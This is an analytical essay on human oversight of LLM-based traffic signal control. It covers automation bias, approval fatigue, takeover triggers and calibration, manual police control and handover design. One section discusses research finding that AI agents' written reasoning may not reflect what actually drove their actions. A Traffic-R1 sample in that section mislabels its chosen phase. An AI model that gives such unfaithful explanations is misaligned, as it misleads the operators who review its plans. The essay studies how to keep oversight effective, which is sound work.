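Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An AI that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust in daily work, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because users would have less reason to expect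 them.

Bad advice sometimes has a smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). If the AI were wrong on 5% of images, the average reader would still gain about 12 points. Advice can improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is the job of someone who approves signal plans.

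The students' larger losses in the X-ray results, together with a finding from air traffic control, are a reason not to leave approval to the newest staff. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students were more willing to use AI than experienced controllers were, and air traffic control is closer to the work of a traffic management centre than radiology is. However, willingness to use AI does not show who would catch more of its errors.

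In simulated road traffic management, participants adjusted their decisions to how reliable an aid was, even when nobody had told them. An operator could similarly learn that a model handles roadworks badly, if its mistakes are frequent and visible enough.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue from other people's research, and their evidence comes mainly from users of AI agents, including programmers. They give no rate at which attention declines, and signal engineers may behave differently from programmers.

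Fatigue is plausible in a control room because operators review many plans and few are wrong. An operator who handles half of the 48 exceptions an hour sees 192 in an eight-hour shift. If 2% are wrong, about four need correcting. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the operator sees a bad plan about once every five shifts. The street is safer overall, but the operator gets almost no practice in finding errors and has good reason to expect the next plan to be fine.

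Skill can fade for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues trace the argument to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the difficult cases but takes away the routine work that prepares them for those cases. Xinhua quotes a Shanghai officer who recalls that most of the force used to spend the morning peak at congested spots, adjusting signals by hand. AI now frees officers for other duties, which is a benefit, but it also gives them less practice at the work they would have to do if the system failed. Traffic-R1's reduction in staff hours has the same drawback. The trial could not show any loss of skill, because the operators went back to manual control every other week.

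Feedback mode should preserve more skill than autonomous mode, since people still have to think about plans. In laboratory control tasks, people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation.

People may keep an AI's biases after they stop using it. In the 2026 experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice about one kind of sample, then classified more samples without it. A warning about AI errors reduced the bias they carried over from the AI. An operator who has approved a model's plans for months might therefore repeat its mistakes during a takeover, when regaining awareness of the traffic is already hard.

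### Explanations that persuade

One argument for using an LLM is that the operator can read its reasons. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually produced the decision. It can be unfaithful even when every fact in it is true, and this is hard to detect because the text is fluent either way. Zou and colleagues raise this objection to systems in which an LLM explains another controller's choices, since the explanation may not match that controller's logic. They present Traffic-R1's own reasoning as transparent, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions.

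In one of Traffic-R1's sample answers, the model gave a misleading description of the phase it chose. It picked the phase for north–south through traffic because many students were waiting to cross, and it called the phase a "pedestrian crossing". The prompt template defines that phase as a green light for cars in the through lanes. The choice may still have been right, because pedestrians often cross alongside parallel traffic. But an operator who read only the explanation could believe that all cars would be stopped while the students crossed.

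Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affected its decision by changing the input that the reason cites. In another sample, Traffic-R1 gave east–west traffic the green for an ambulance even though 20 vehicles were queuing on the north approach. If the model still chose east–west with the ambulance removed from the input, the ambulance was probably not the real reason. The test needs many cases and repeated runs because an LLM's answers can vary. Zou and colleagues present their samples as proof of logical reasoning but don't report such a test.

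Telling people more about a machine's reasoning does not necessarily help them reject its errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants with a more transparent version of Caskade followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for other participants. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had too few error trials to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The experiment does not support the idea that an explanation alone makes approval safe.

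### Better displays and selective review

Defenders of human approval can reply that many of these failures come from poor design. Mitchell and colleagues, who are among the critics, would keep oversight. They recommend interfaces that keep people aware of the situation and make them pause at important decisions. They also recommend staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue and regular practice of the underlying skill.

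A useful display for a signal plan would show the current and proposed green times side by side, mark the largest changes, and put the camera view next to any reported incident. For major changes, the operator could look at the traffic and choose a response before seeing the model's. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. It takes longer, so it suits a new plan for a hospital district better than a five-second adjustment.

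Confidence scores are a less certain remedy. In an experiment with a decision aid, people relied less on advice that came with low confidence, but they took longer, felt a heavier workload and performed no better overall. An LLM's stated confidence may also be wrong, which would lead people to focus on the wrong plans.

Selective review makes better use of operators' limited attention. A city could require approval when a plan changes a green by more than 20%, affects a school or hospital, or relies on a detector whose readings conflict with those of nearby detectors. Suppose 480 of the 48,000 decisions made each hour, or 1%, are wrong. If software picked 48 decisions an hour at random, operators would see about one bad decision every two hours. If the approval rules instead picked 48 an hour and a quarter were bad, operators would see 12 bad decisions an hour and have good reason to stay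 alert. Even then, 468 bad decisions an hour would take effect without review. Selective review therefore depends on the safety filter and the conventional controller to limit the harm from decisions that operators don't see.

A city can also measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by mixing known bad plans into their work, while blocking those plans from reaching the signals. If the reviewers caught 54 of 60 such plans over three months, the rate would be 90%, give or take about eight points. The test plans should include subtle errors, such as the right response on the wrong lane, because a reviewer who catches every missing pedestrian phase may still miss the subtle ones.

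## When control should pass to a human

A human takeover makes sense only if a person is likely to outperform the model by enough to outweigh the disruption the takeover causes. Most of the evidence on how well people control traffic comes from police officers who ran ordinary signals by hand at special events and during rush hour.

### A rule for takeover

Control should pass to a person when

(p − q) × L > D

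Here p is the chance that the model's action is wrong, q is the chance that the operator's would be wrong in the same situation, L is the loss from a wrong action, and D is the loss from waiting for the operator. L and D can both be measured in vehicle-hours. One vehicle-hour is one vehicle delayed for an hour, or 60 vehicles delayed for a minute each.

If p is 0.15, q is 0.05 and L is 60 vehicle-hours, a takeover saves (0.15 − 0.05) × 60 = 6 vehicle-hours on average. The human should then take over if D is 4 vehicle-hours, but the model should stay in control if D is 8.

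These values are illustrative, and q is the hardest to replace with a real value because researchers rarely measure it. Traffic-R1's 85% agreement with traffic managers on written incidents is not good evidence for a p of 0.15, because that test counts the managers' choice as correct, which makes q zero by definition. In practice q is above zero. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that people can fail to intervene effectively and can introduce errors of their own.

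D depends on who takes over. An operator in the control room may need only a minute or two, but an officer has to travel to the intersection. If a wrong action does its damage evenly over a 30-minute incident, an officer who arrives after 12 minutes can prevent only 60% of it, so 2.4 of the expected 6 vehicle-hours are already lost. D also includes any harm at other intersections that the operator stops watching.

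L varies by intersection. In *Selection and allocation of manual traffic control points and personnel during emergencies*, Parr, Wolshon and colleagues (2015) found that some intersections, such as those on roads where all lanes run outbound, may need two or more officers during an evacuation. If L is 200 vehicle-hours at such an intersection and D is 8, takeover is worthwhile once p exceeds 9%, compared with 18% if L is 60.

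### How accurate an alarm must be

Nobody knows p for each decision, so the system needs a trigger, a sign that the model is probably wrong. With the values above and a D of 4, a takeover saves an average of 53 vehicle-hours if the model was wrong and adds 7 if it was right. One justified takeover offsets about seven needless ones. This assumes the operator does as well on cases the model gets wrong as on other cases, which is too optimistic if a false report causes both to err.

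Even so, a trigger can easily be too sensitive, because most decisions are right. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, and a trigger catches 60% of them but also goes off on 5% of the good ones. The chance that the model is wrong when the alarm sounds is

0.02 × 0.60 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 20%

When p is 0.20, takeover saves almost 9 vehicle-hours and is worthwhile even if D is 8. If the trigger instead goes off on 10% of good decisions, p falls to 0.11, the saving falls to 3.5 vehicle-hours, and takeover is not worthwhile even if D is 4.

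A city could wait for two such triggers to go off together before passing control to a human. If the triggers err independently, the chance that the model is wrong when control passes rises from 20% with one trigger to 75% with two, but only 36% of wrong decisions set off both. The increase would be smaller if both triggers used the same detector data.

### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm |
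|---|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Crashes, fires and other events on a fixed list | Unreported events and those not on the list | An officer travels to an intersection the model could have handled |
| Model uncertainty | Situations where the model's answers vary | Mistakes the model makes consistently | An operator studies a choice between two equally good phases |
| Disagreement with a conventional controller | Large departures from normal control | Errors that both make from the same bad data | An operator cancels a good response to an incident |
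| Repeated filter interventions | A model that keeps requesting illegal changes | Legal changes that do harm | A short check, since the filter has already blocked the changes |
| Queue blocking an upstream junction | Congestion that is spreading | The cause, and any harm done before the queue gets there | An operator disrupts coordination to clear a queue that was about to move |
| Detector fault | Missing or impossible data | Wrong data that look plausible | An operator checks a camera when fallback is already coping |
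| Operator's judgement | Things that no sensor reports | Intersections nobody is watching | Manual control makes ordinary traffic slower |

Police forces already use lists of incident types. The Lakewood Police Department in the United States authorises officers to switch signals to manual operation at collisions and fire scenes, when signals malfunction, during event congestion, in bad weather, or when a patrol supervisor tells them to. Such a list is easy to follow and to check afterwards, but it does not reflect how well the controller is performing. A city that uses an LLM could estimate p separately for each type of incident and remove from the list those that the model handles well.

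Disagreement between the LLM and a conventional controller is a poor trigger for human takeover during a reported incident, because the LLM is there to respond differently. In the earlier crash example, max-pressure gives the green to the blocked east–west approach, while a correct LLM gives it to north–south traffic. An alarm then would call an operator to review a decision that was already good. Disagreement that lasts ten minutes without a reported incident is more suspicious, because either the LLM is wrong or something has happened on the road that the operator should know about.

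Handing control to a human after repeated filter interventions produces few false alarms if the model's faults are rare and random. At HeraldLight's lower error rate of 0.16%, the chance of at least three faulty outputs in any ten decisions is about one in two million, so three in ten almost certainly have a common cause. The threshold would have to be higher for a model that often outputs green times above the maximum in heavy traffic, since the filter can simply trim them.

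Queues that reach the next junction upstream are a stronger reason to call someone, because they also stop traffic that was not heading for the jam. Quinn, Montgomery and May (1988), in *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks*, describe this on Rama IV Road in Bangkok. On the first day of a trial of coordinated signals, the recommended timings let a queue back up into the upstream junction. Engineers changed the offset between the two signals, which gave traffic about 25 seconds to cross the upstream junction before its green ended. There was no trouble if the back of the queue was moving by the end of that green. A camera could check directly whether the queue is moving by then, and a person can correct the offset without running the signals by hand.

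Ordinary detectors are less suited to the task. According to the National Academies, detectors that measure flow at a fixed point lose accuracy in saturated traffic. A detector near the stop line can register a standing vehicle but not whether 10 or 60 more are waiting behind it.

For most detector faults, automatic fallback matters more than human takeover. The exception is a fault on an approach that also has a crash, because the fallback controller cannot measure the queue but an operator with a camera can see it. Operators can also decide to take over in similar cases, such as when a crowd is about to leave a stadium, but only at intersections that somebody is watching.

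### OracleTSC and the model's uncertainty

*OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an uncertain LLM can explain the same traffic in different ways and choose a different phase each time, a problem it calls reasoning drift. Longer or more detailed reasoning did not fix it.

One way to measure the problem is semantic entropy. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, which here is the phase they choose:

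entropy = −sum, over the phases chosen, of s × log₂(s)

Here, s is the share of answers that choose a given phase. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If nine choose one phase and one chooses another, it is 0.47. If the answers split evenly between two phases, it is 1.

Jacob and colleagues used a version of this measure in training, penalising the model for inconsistent answers. They also subtracted a fixed amount from its reward, so that phase changes with almost no benefit counted against it. In simulation, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model cut average travel time by 75% and queues by 67%. These large reductions partly reflect how badly the untrained model did, and they do not claim to beat the best specialist controllers.

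Semantic entropy could also trigger a takeover. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier research that links it to the chance that a model is wrong. It is fairly quick to calculate with a fast model such as CoLLMLight, which should take about 2.5 seconds to produce ten answers for one intersection, the same time it takes to produce one answer for each of ten intersections.

High entropy can also be harmless. If 12 vehicles are waiting on each of two approaches, the model may split its answers evenly because either phase is acceptable. The alarm should therefore also depend on L, so that, for example, uncertainty between two short queues does not trigger it.

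A model's answers can have low entropy and still be seriously wrong. If a report puts a crash in the wrong lane, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times. Training like OracleTSC's could make this more common, because it partly rewards consistency whether or not the answer is right. The rest of the reward depends on traffic and should correct some of these errors. Even so, an entropy threshold chosen before training may no longer work afterwards.

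### Why stated confidence needs calibration

The model could state its confidence with each decision, and a human could take over when that confidence is low. This method is simple, but it depends on the confidence being calibrated, meaning that decisions with a stated confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time. Nothing guarantees this, because an LLM produces the figure in the same way as the rest of its answer.

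Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, but only 850 are right. Anyone who trusted the stated figure would set p at 0.05, the same as q, and would never take over. The real p is 0.15, so with an L of 60, each takeover would save an average of 6 vehicle-hours, minus any lost while waiting.

To calibrate the figure, engineers can replay past incidents in a simulator, test the model's action against the alternatives, and compare its success rate with its stated confidence. They need many incidents because small samples give wide margins of error. If the model is wrong in 15% of cases, the margin is about 5 percentage points with 200 incidents and about 13 with 30. In the earlier example, with a D of 4, the takeover threshold is a p of about 12%, so 30 incidents could not show whether the model is above or below it.

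Engineers also have to calibrate the model's confidence separately for incidents and routine traffic. Suppose a model is right in 98% of 10,000 routine decisions and 70% of 100 incident decisions. Its overall accuracy is 97.7%, so a stated confidence of 98% looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though the model is wrong in 30% of incident decisions, where a takeover matters most. Engineers have to repeat the calibration for each new version of the model.

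### How well police officers control signals

Parr and Wolshon (2015), in *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies*, give the most detailed comparison. They filmed officers directing traffic at three intersections in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and one in Miami Gardens, Florida. They used the film to build a statistical model of when an officer ends a green, then compared it with actuated control in the traffic simulator VISSIM. The table gives the average delay per vehicle.

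| Intersection | Events | Vehicles per hour | Officer | Actuated control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Roosevelt | 4 | 1,033–1,983 | 28–45 s | 8–19 s |
| Nicholson and Lee | 2 | about 1,545 | 24 s and 61 s | 8 s and 18 s |
| Stanford and Perkins | 2 | 2,622 and 3,197 | 98 s and 123 s | 72 s and 81 s |
| NW 183 Street and NW 27 Avenue | 1 | 3,460 | 58 s | 57 s |

Actuated control had the shorter average delay every time, but its advantage shrank as traffic grew, and at the busiest intersection the difference was not statistically significant. At two of the three busiest events, drivers stopped less often under the officer. At Stanford and Perkins on the worse day, total delay over the whole event was about 49 vehicle-hours higher under the officer than under actuated control, close to the 60 assumed for L above.

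Parr and Wolshon suggest two causes. Officers held greens for a long time, with average cycles of 194 to 455 seconds, and fewer vehicles per second cross as a green goes on. They also used a button that only moves the signal to the next phase, so they could not skip one. In the first Nicholson and Roosevelt simulation, actuated control ran the left-turn phase 15 times and each main phase 92 times, whereas the officer had to serve the left turn in every cycle. A control panel that lets the operator choose any phase would remove the second problem.

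The comparison may favor the actuated signals. Parr and Wolshon counted vehicles leaving each intersection and adjusted the simulated demand until the simulated departures matched. If a queue never cleared, more vehicles were arriving than leaving, so the simulation may include too few vehicles. The officers would then have handled heavier traffic than the actuated controller did in the simulation.

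Parr and Wolshon also conclude that officers in the two cities made similar decisions, so an officer from one could work just as well in the other, but their own test only weakly supports this. When they applied a model of a Baton Rouge officer to the Miami Gardens intersection, the average cycle was 438 seconds, more than twice the 194 seconds in their footage of that intersection.

In a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo, Ding, He and colleagues (2015) had real officers control event traffic in a simulator and modelled their choices in *Modeling Traffic Control Agency Decision Behavior for Multimodal Manual Signal Control*. In the model, the "pressure" to serve a phase depends on the queues of vehicles and pedestrians and on how long the phase has been red. The officer switches phases when the pressures meet set conditions and the minimum green is over. Basic max-pressure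 control has no term for time spent on red, so the modelled officer better protects a few drivers waiting on a side street.

In the University at Buffalo's *Traffic Control Agency Behavior Modeling*, campus police coped with uncertain event traffic, but their years of experience did not predict their results. The study included only four experiments, so it is weak evidence about officers in general. A city still has reason to measure q for its own staff rather than assume that its most senior operator has the lowest q.

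### Where manual control helps

Police officers do best at a single junction with more traffic than it can serve. Parr and Wolshon describe a six-evening trial at an isolated junction in Bangkok, which alternated police control with fixed signal timings. Under police control, delays were lower, queues were shorter and more vehicles got through. At Fort Belvoir, Virginia, a 1953 survey of ten intersections found the highest capacities where officers were in control, and engineers recommended widening only two of 31 overloaded approaches.

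Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared police with an actuated signal at congested junctions in Israel and found that the officers' main advantage was their long cycles. Each change of phase wastes a few seconds, so fewer changes leave more green time. In one example, an intersection loses 20 seconds per cycle to yellow and red clearance. That adds up to ten minutes an hour with a 120-second cycle but only five with a 240-second cycle, so the longer cycle gives 10% more total green time. In Israel, manual control raised capacity by up to 9%.

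This advantage is limited because vehicle flow fell quickly after about 55 seconds of green. In the example, a 9% drop in average flow would cancel the gain from the longer cycle. Mahalel and colleagues also argue that an automatic controller could use the same long cycles, so a city can get much of this benefit without a takeover.

Long greens also delay traffic on the other approaches, and FHWA points out that serving a long queue eventually causes more delay there than it saves. Ten more seconds of green let about five more vehicles through in each lane. If each would otherwise have waited another minute, this saves 300 vehicle-seconds in one lane, but 40 vehicles waiting on other approaches would lose a total of 400.

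Some of the advantage comes from taking risks that a signal plan would not allow. Vajeeran and De Silva (2018), in *Identification of Effective Intersection Control Strategies During Peak Hours*, studied four police-run junctions in Sri Lanka. At Kohuwala, the conflicting lanes had to carry the equivalent of 2,209 cars an hour, but the junction could discharge only about 1,860. Officers coped by letting streams of traffic merge, which Vajeeran and De Silva consider unsafe given how aggressively people drive there. They could not design a workable signal plan for that junction, so they could not compare delays under signals with delays under the officers.

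At the other three junctions, which had spare capacity, new signal plans did better than the police in simulation. Total delay at Maliban was 64 vehicle-hours with signals and 93 with officers. The officers favoured the main road, where one stream waited 37 seconds, compared with 42 under the signals, but drivers turning out of the side road waited 206 seconds instead of 112. The paper's summary gives different totals for two of the junctions, though the signals still did better at both. The simulation also gave the officers fixed average timings, so they could not react to each queue.

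### Where manual control harms coordination

An officer at one junction cannot see the queues at the next three, which makes it hard to coordinate linked signals. In the Rama IV Road trial, coordinated signals at four linked junctions cut delay by an average of 6% compared with police control, and by 21% on the best day, which had no incidents. Parr and Wolshon's review reports a 21% improvement, probably from that day, and omits the average. It adds that police still had to step in when major incidents reduced the road's capacity.

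The gap between 6% and 21% suggests that automatic coordination loses much of its advantage when something goes wrong, which is also when a person can help most. But the figures are rough, because the trial lasted only nine days and traffic varied a lot from day to day. The signals also followed fixed plans, so a modern adaptive controller or an LLM might lose less of its advantage during an incident.

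Automation also frees people for other work. Quinn and colleagues planned a larger Bangkok experiment partly so that police could leave the control box and patrol the streets for incidents. They intended to teach officers to handle incidents without returning to manual signal control. Moving a stalled bus that is blocking a lane, for example, helps more than any change to the lights.

Even large crowds do not always require manual control. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Empirical Study in Florida Found That Signal Retiming Effectively Reduced Average Travel* (2023) reports that new signal timings cut average travel time on main roads by more than 40% for drivers arriving at baseball games in Fort Myers, though the effect was much smaller after the games. In downtown Atlanta, timings prepared before large events let officers concentrate on enforcing the traffic plan and protecting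 pedestrians (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025).

### Early takeover or automatic control

The argument for early takeover is that congestion gets harder to clear as it grows. Suppose that in each 120-second cycle, five more vehicles join the queue in a lane than leave it. A 400-metre lane holds about 57 vehicles, so it fills in 23 minutes and then blocks the junction behind it. An officer who needs 20 minutes to get there has to leave within three minutes of the queue forming to arrive before that happens. If the city waits for proof that the model has failed, the officer will arrive after the queue has spread.

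Early takeover also produces more false alarms, and the studies of police officers show that unneeded takeovers can increase delay. At the quieter Baton Rouge intersections, officers more than doubled the average delay. An operator who takes over one junction early may also be busy when a worse incident happens elsewhere. FHWA notes that when demand exceeds capacity, queues keep growing even if the signal uses its capacity efficiently, so in ordinary heavy congestion a person may have no better option.

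The evidence therefore favours leaving routine congestion to automatic control, especially on coordinated roads, and calling an operator early for crashes, fires and blocked junctions. The operator need not take over as soon as they are called. A city could use an early alarm to prompt them to check a camera view, which takes a minute of attention, and they would take over only if they saw that the model was wrong. This lowers D, because the operator is already watching when they have to decide whether to take over.

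None of these studies compares a person with a language model. An experiment could do this by giving the same incidents to the model alone, to an operator alone, and to the two together. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding form of oversight, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The experiment would test for synergy, and it could also show that the two do worse together, for example because the operator cancels good decisions.

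The Buffalo project has shown that real officers can control simulated traffic, so the equipment exists. Each incident should start from identical traffic, and the simulation should run in real time so that the operator's delay affects the results. Some incidents should involve false reports and some should occur on coordinated roads. Researchers should record the longest waits as well as the average. To distinguish a 15% error rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence, they would need about 140 incidents each for the model and the operator.

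## How control is handed to an operator and back

An operator who takes over cannot change the lights immediately. Pedestrians may be halfway across the road, the model may have already sent a decision to the signal cabinet, or an ambulance may need the green first. Researchers have hardly tested handovers from language models, so the sequence described here combines ordinary signal practice with design choices that a city could make differently.

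### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins with an alarm or a request from the operator. The operator then accepts control of a named intersection, since several alarms may be open at once. Until someone accepts, the model or its fallback should keep choosing signal phases, because an unanswered alarm would otherwise leave the intersection uncontrolled.

Once the operator accepts, software blocks the model from sending changes to the signal. This lock belongs in the local controller or the safety filter, not in the model's prompt. It must also stop replies already on their way. HeraldLight's signal model took about nine seconds to answer, so a reply requested three seconds before the takeover would arrive about six seconds after it and could reverse the operator's first command. One remedy is to number each period of control and mark every command with that number. If the model's commands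 are marked 41, the controller switches to 42 when the operator accepts, then rejects any command still marked 41.

The model can keep reading traffic data and making proposals, as long as it cannot carry them out. The lock should also cover settings the model changed earlier. If it gave a blocked lane a weight of zero, the operator should see that weight and decide whether to keep it.

If an operator and a model have equal authority over a signal, their conflicting commands could cause a crash. For example, an operator might hold north–south traffic on red while a tow truck works in the junction. The model detects a growing queue and requests a green for it. The safety filter passes the request because it breaks no timing rule, and cars drive towards the truck. Milder disagreements waste time. If the operator and the model reverse each other every 20 seconds and each change needs six seconds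 of yellow and red clearance, the signal spends 30% of its time changing.

After the lock, the current phase finishes safely and the operator's command runs. Neighbouring signals then have to adapt. If ten vehicles a minute enter a 400-metre lane that holds 57, a red light fills about half the lane in three minutes, and the queue blocks the junction behind it in almost six. The system should warn the operator well before that and shorten the green phase that feeds the lane. Models at neighbouring intersections also need to receive notice of the change of control, or they will plan for green phases that no longer occur.

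### From the command to the new green

At an example intersection, the walk signal lasts seven seconds, pedestrian clearance 14 seconds, yellow four seconds and all-red two seconds. The operator requests the other green six seconds into the walk signal.

| Seconds after the command | What the signal shows | Time left in that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walk | 1 s |
| 1 | Flashing "don't walk" | 14 s |
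| 15 | Yellow | 4 s |
| 19 | Red on all sides | 2 s |
| 21 | New green | |

The wait is 1 + 14 + 4 + 2 = 21 seconds. A 15-second minimum green would have ended nine seconds after the command, so the time allowed for pedestrians to cross determines the wait. If the command came at the start of the walk signal, the wait would be 27 seconds. If nobody was crossing and the minimum green was over, it would be six.

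The draft standard from the Joint Committee on the NTCIP protects pedestrians in the same way. It defines a "force off" command that ends a green but has no effect during the walk signal or pedestrian clearance. The command works only while the sender maintains it, and only if traffic is waiting on a conflicting phase. In the example, a brief force off at second 0 would do nothing, so the central software has to maintain the command for 15 seconds and register demand for the other phase.

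An operator who sees no change for 15 seconds may press the button again. If the button means "go to the next phase", the second press could skip the phase the operator wanted. A button that requests a specific phase avoids this, because a second press requests the same phase. A countdown to the new green also gives the operator less reason to press again.

An approaching train can shorten the timeline. Under TxDOT's *Railroad Preemption Operation Specification*, an advance warning of a train ends the walk signal at once and may shorten the pedestrian clearance. If engineers set the shorter clearance at ten seconds, the new green could start after 16 seconds instead of 21. A remote operator should not have this option, since an ordinary traffic jam does not justify giving people less time to cross.

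### Which command wins

Signal controllers already rank urgent requests. Besides preemption, they can offer priority, which adjusts the timings for a bus or truck without breaking coordination. According to the National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of their signal manual, preemption always takes precedence at an intersection, and engineers need to rank trains above emergency vehicles. TxDOT's *Preempt Priorities* cites the same rule for trains from the Texas manual. If two requests have equal rank, the controller serves whichever came first.

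No such general rule settles how a police panel ranks against a remote operator. A sensible complete order would be:

1. The conflict monitor, which can put the signal on flashing red
2. Preemption for trains
3. Preemption for emergency vehicles
4. A police officer at the cabinet
5. A remote operator
6. The language model, including any bus priority it manages
7. The conventional controller's own plan

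The officer's commands should override the remote operator's because the officer can see the whole junction and may be standing in it. A train has to take priority over both, since it cannot stop in time. The case for giving emergency vehicles the same priority is weaker. For example, an officer may know that a fallen tree blocks the ambulance's route, and the automatic green then only holds up other traffic. But the officer could radio the crew, which is safer than letting every manual command cancel an ambulance's green.

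Preemption's high rank also makes a false request more harmful. The National Academies warn that a defective detector can produce "phantom" preemptions, which would lock out the operator for no reason. A preemption therefore needs a maximum duration, and the operator needs to see that it is active. The operator may still have some choices during a real preemption, since the controller can serve any phase that doesn't conflict with a long freight train while it passes.

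When the preemption ends, control should return to the operator or the model, whichever had it before. If the controller always returned to the model as "normal operation", an ambulance passing during a human takeover would end the takeover without anyone deciding to. The National Academies add that each controller implements preemption slightly differently and recommend testing it in the workshop before use. That test should include an ambulance arriving during a human takeover.

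In the draft from the Joint Committee on the NTCIP, enabling manual control at the cabinet registers demand on every movement. The officer's button then advances the signal only during intervals that engineers have marked as variable, so an officer cannot cut short a yellow unless it has been marked that way. The demand on every movement probably helps explain why officers in Baton Rouge could not skip an empty left-turn phase.

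### What the operator needs to see

A takeover screen has to answer a few questions quickly. In the earlier crash example, it might show this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Current phase and time remaining | North–south green, at least 8 seconds left |
| Who has control | Language model; no preemption active |
| The model's recent actions and stated reasons | Eastbound weight cut to zero 4 minutes ago because of a reported crash |
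| Failed sensors | Eastbound stop-line detector silent for 3 minutes |
| Pending changes | Five seconds of green to move from east–west to north–south in the next cycle |
| What happens if nobody acts | Eastbound queue reaches the upstream junction in about 18 minutes |

The detector in the example may be silent because it has failed, or because the crash stopped every vehicle before it got there. A camera view would show which is true.

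The last row assumes that the queue starts at 12 vehicles and gains five a cycle, the same rate as in the earlier example of a growing queue. This forecast is more useful than a long explanation because it shows the operator how much time they have to think. Pending changes also matter, because an operator who adds five seconds to a green just before the model's own five-second extension takes effect lengthens the green by ten seconds.

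### Mode confusion

Mode confusion happens when a person believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. It can easily happen with traffic signals, because the lights look the same in every mode.

The draft standard distinguishes "backup mode", in which the controller follows its local plan because commands from outside have stopped arriving, from "standby mode", in which the control centre has ordered it to follow local settings. The lights may behave identically in both modes, but an operator can probably send a new command to a controller in standby mode, while the connection to one in backup mode may be down. An operator who confuses the two could wait several minutes for a change that will not happen.

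A language model adds opportunities for confusion. An operator may leave a proposal on the screen, thinking it needs approval, when the intersection is in autonomous mode and the change will take effect anyway. Or the operator may believe a takeover is still in force after it has expired.

The operator's screen should show the mode that the local controller reports, rather than the last mode the operator requested, and an alarm should go off if the two differ. Having fewer modes would also help, because operators must track many combinations when a city offers autonomous, feedback, manual, backup and standby modes at 1,200 intersections.

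### How long it takes to regain awareness

An operator can accept control with one click before understanding the traffic. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on drivers who take over from automated cars. A driver's gaze toward the road, understanding of the scene, intention to act and ability to control the car develop at different rates, so the moment when the driver first touches the wheel or pedals is an incomplete measure of readiness. By the same reasoning, a city that measures only how fast operators accept an alarm would learn little about how well they take over.

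Feng gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to stop watching a film. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may understand the situation or may simply be complying. A better check for a signal operator would be to ask which lane is blocked, but answering takes time and attention, and a language model could easily ask too many such questions. Feng argues that a question is worthwhile only if it improves the decision enough to justify the time and attention.

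Air traffic controllers are a closer equivalent to signal operators, because they also watch many vehicles through screens. When sixteen professional controllers handled simulated traffic, heavier traffic and more automation both reduced their awareness of the situation. Other work found a similar loss when software detected conflicts between aircraft and left people to resolve them. The controllers also chose worse solutions more often. Any system that leaves incident detection to alarms risks the same problems, because the operator starts each takeover without having followed how the incident developed.

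In one prototype, air traffic controllers answer questions about the traffic at regular intervals while the automation is running, to stay ready for a manual takeover. A traffic management centre could easily do the same, for example by asking an operator every half hour which of three roads has the longest queue.

Neither comparison gives a takeover time that a city could copy. At 50 km/h, a car travels 830 metres in a minute, so a driver may have only seconds to respond. In the crash example, an extra minute adds two or three vehicles to the queue while the local controller prevents conflicting greens. An operator therefore usually has time to look before acting, which a driver often lacks.

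In other ways the operator's task is harder. A driver has one car and sees the road directly, while an operator may not have looked at an intersection for weeks and may have no working camera there. Air traffic controllers can speak to each pilot, but a signal operator cannot ask individual drivers to take another road. The operator can, however, stop an entire approach with a red light, which is impossible with aircraft in mid-air.

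Gaube and colleagues treat handover as the least demanding form of oversight, but it still requires enough awareness for a safe transfer. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. An operator who has accepted control of an intersection but has no camera view or working connection is in that position.

### The San Francisco power cut

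The best-documented case of too many requests for human help comes from self-driving cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion.

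According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the company detected dark signals from about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., almost an hour after the surge began.

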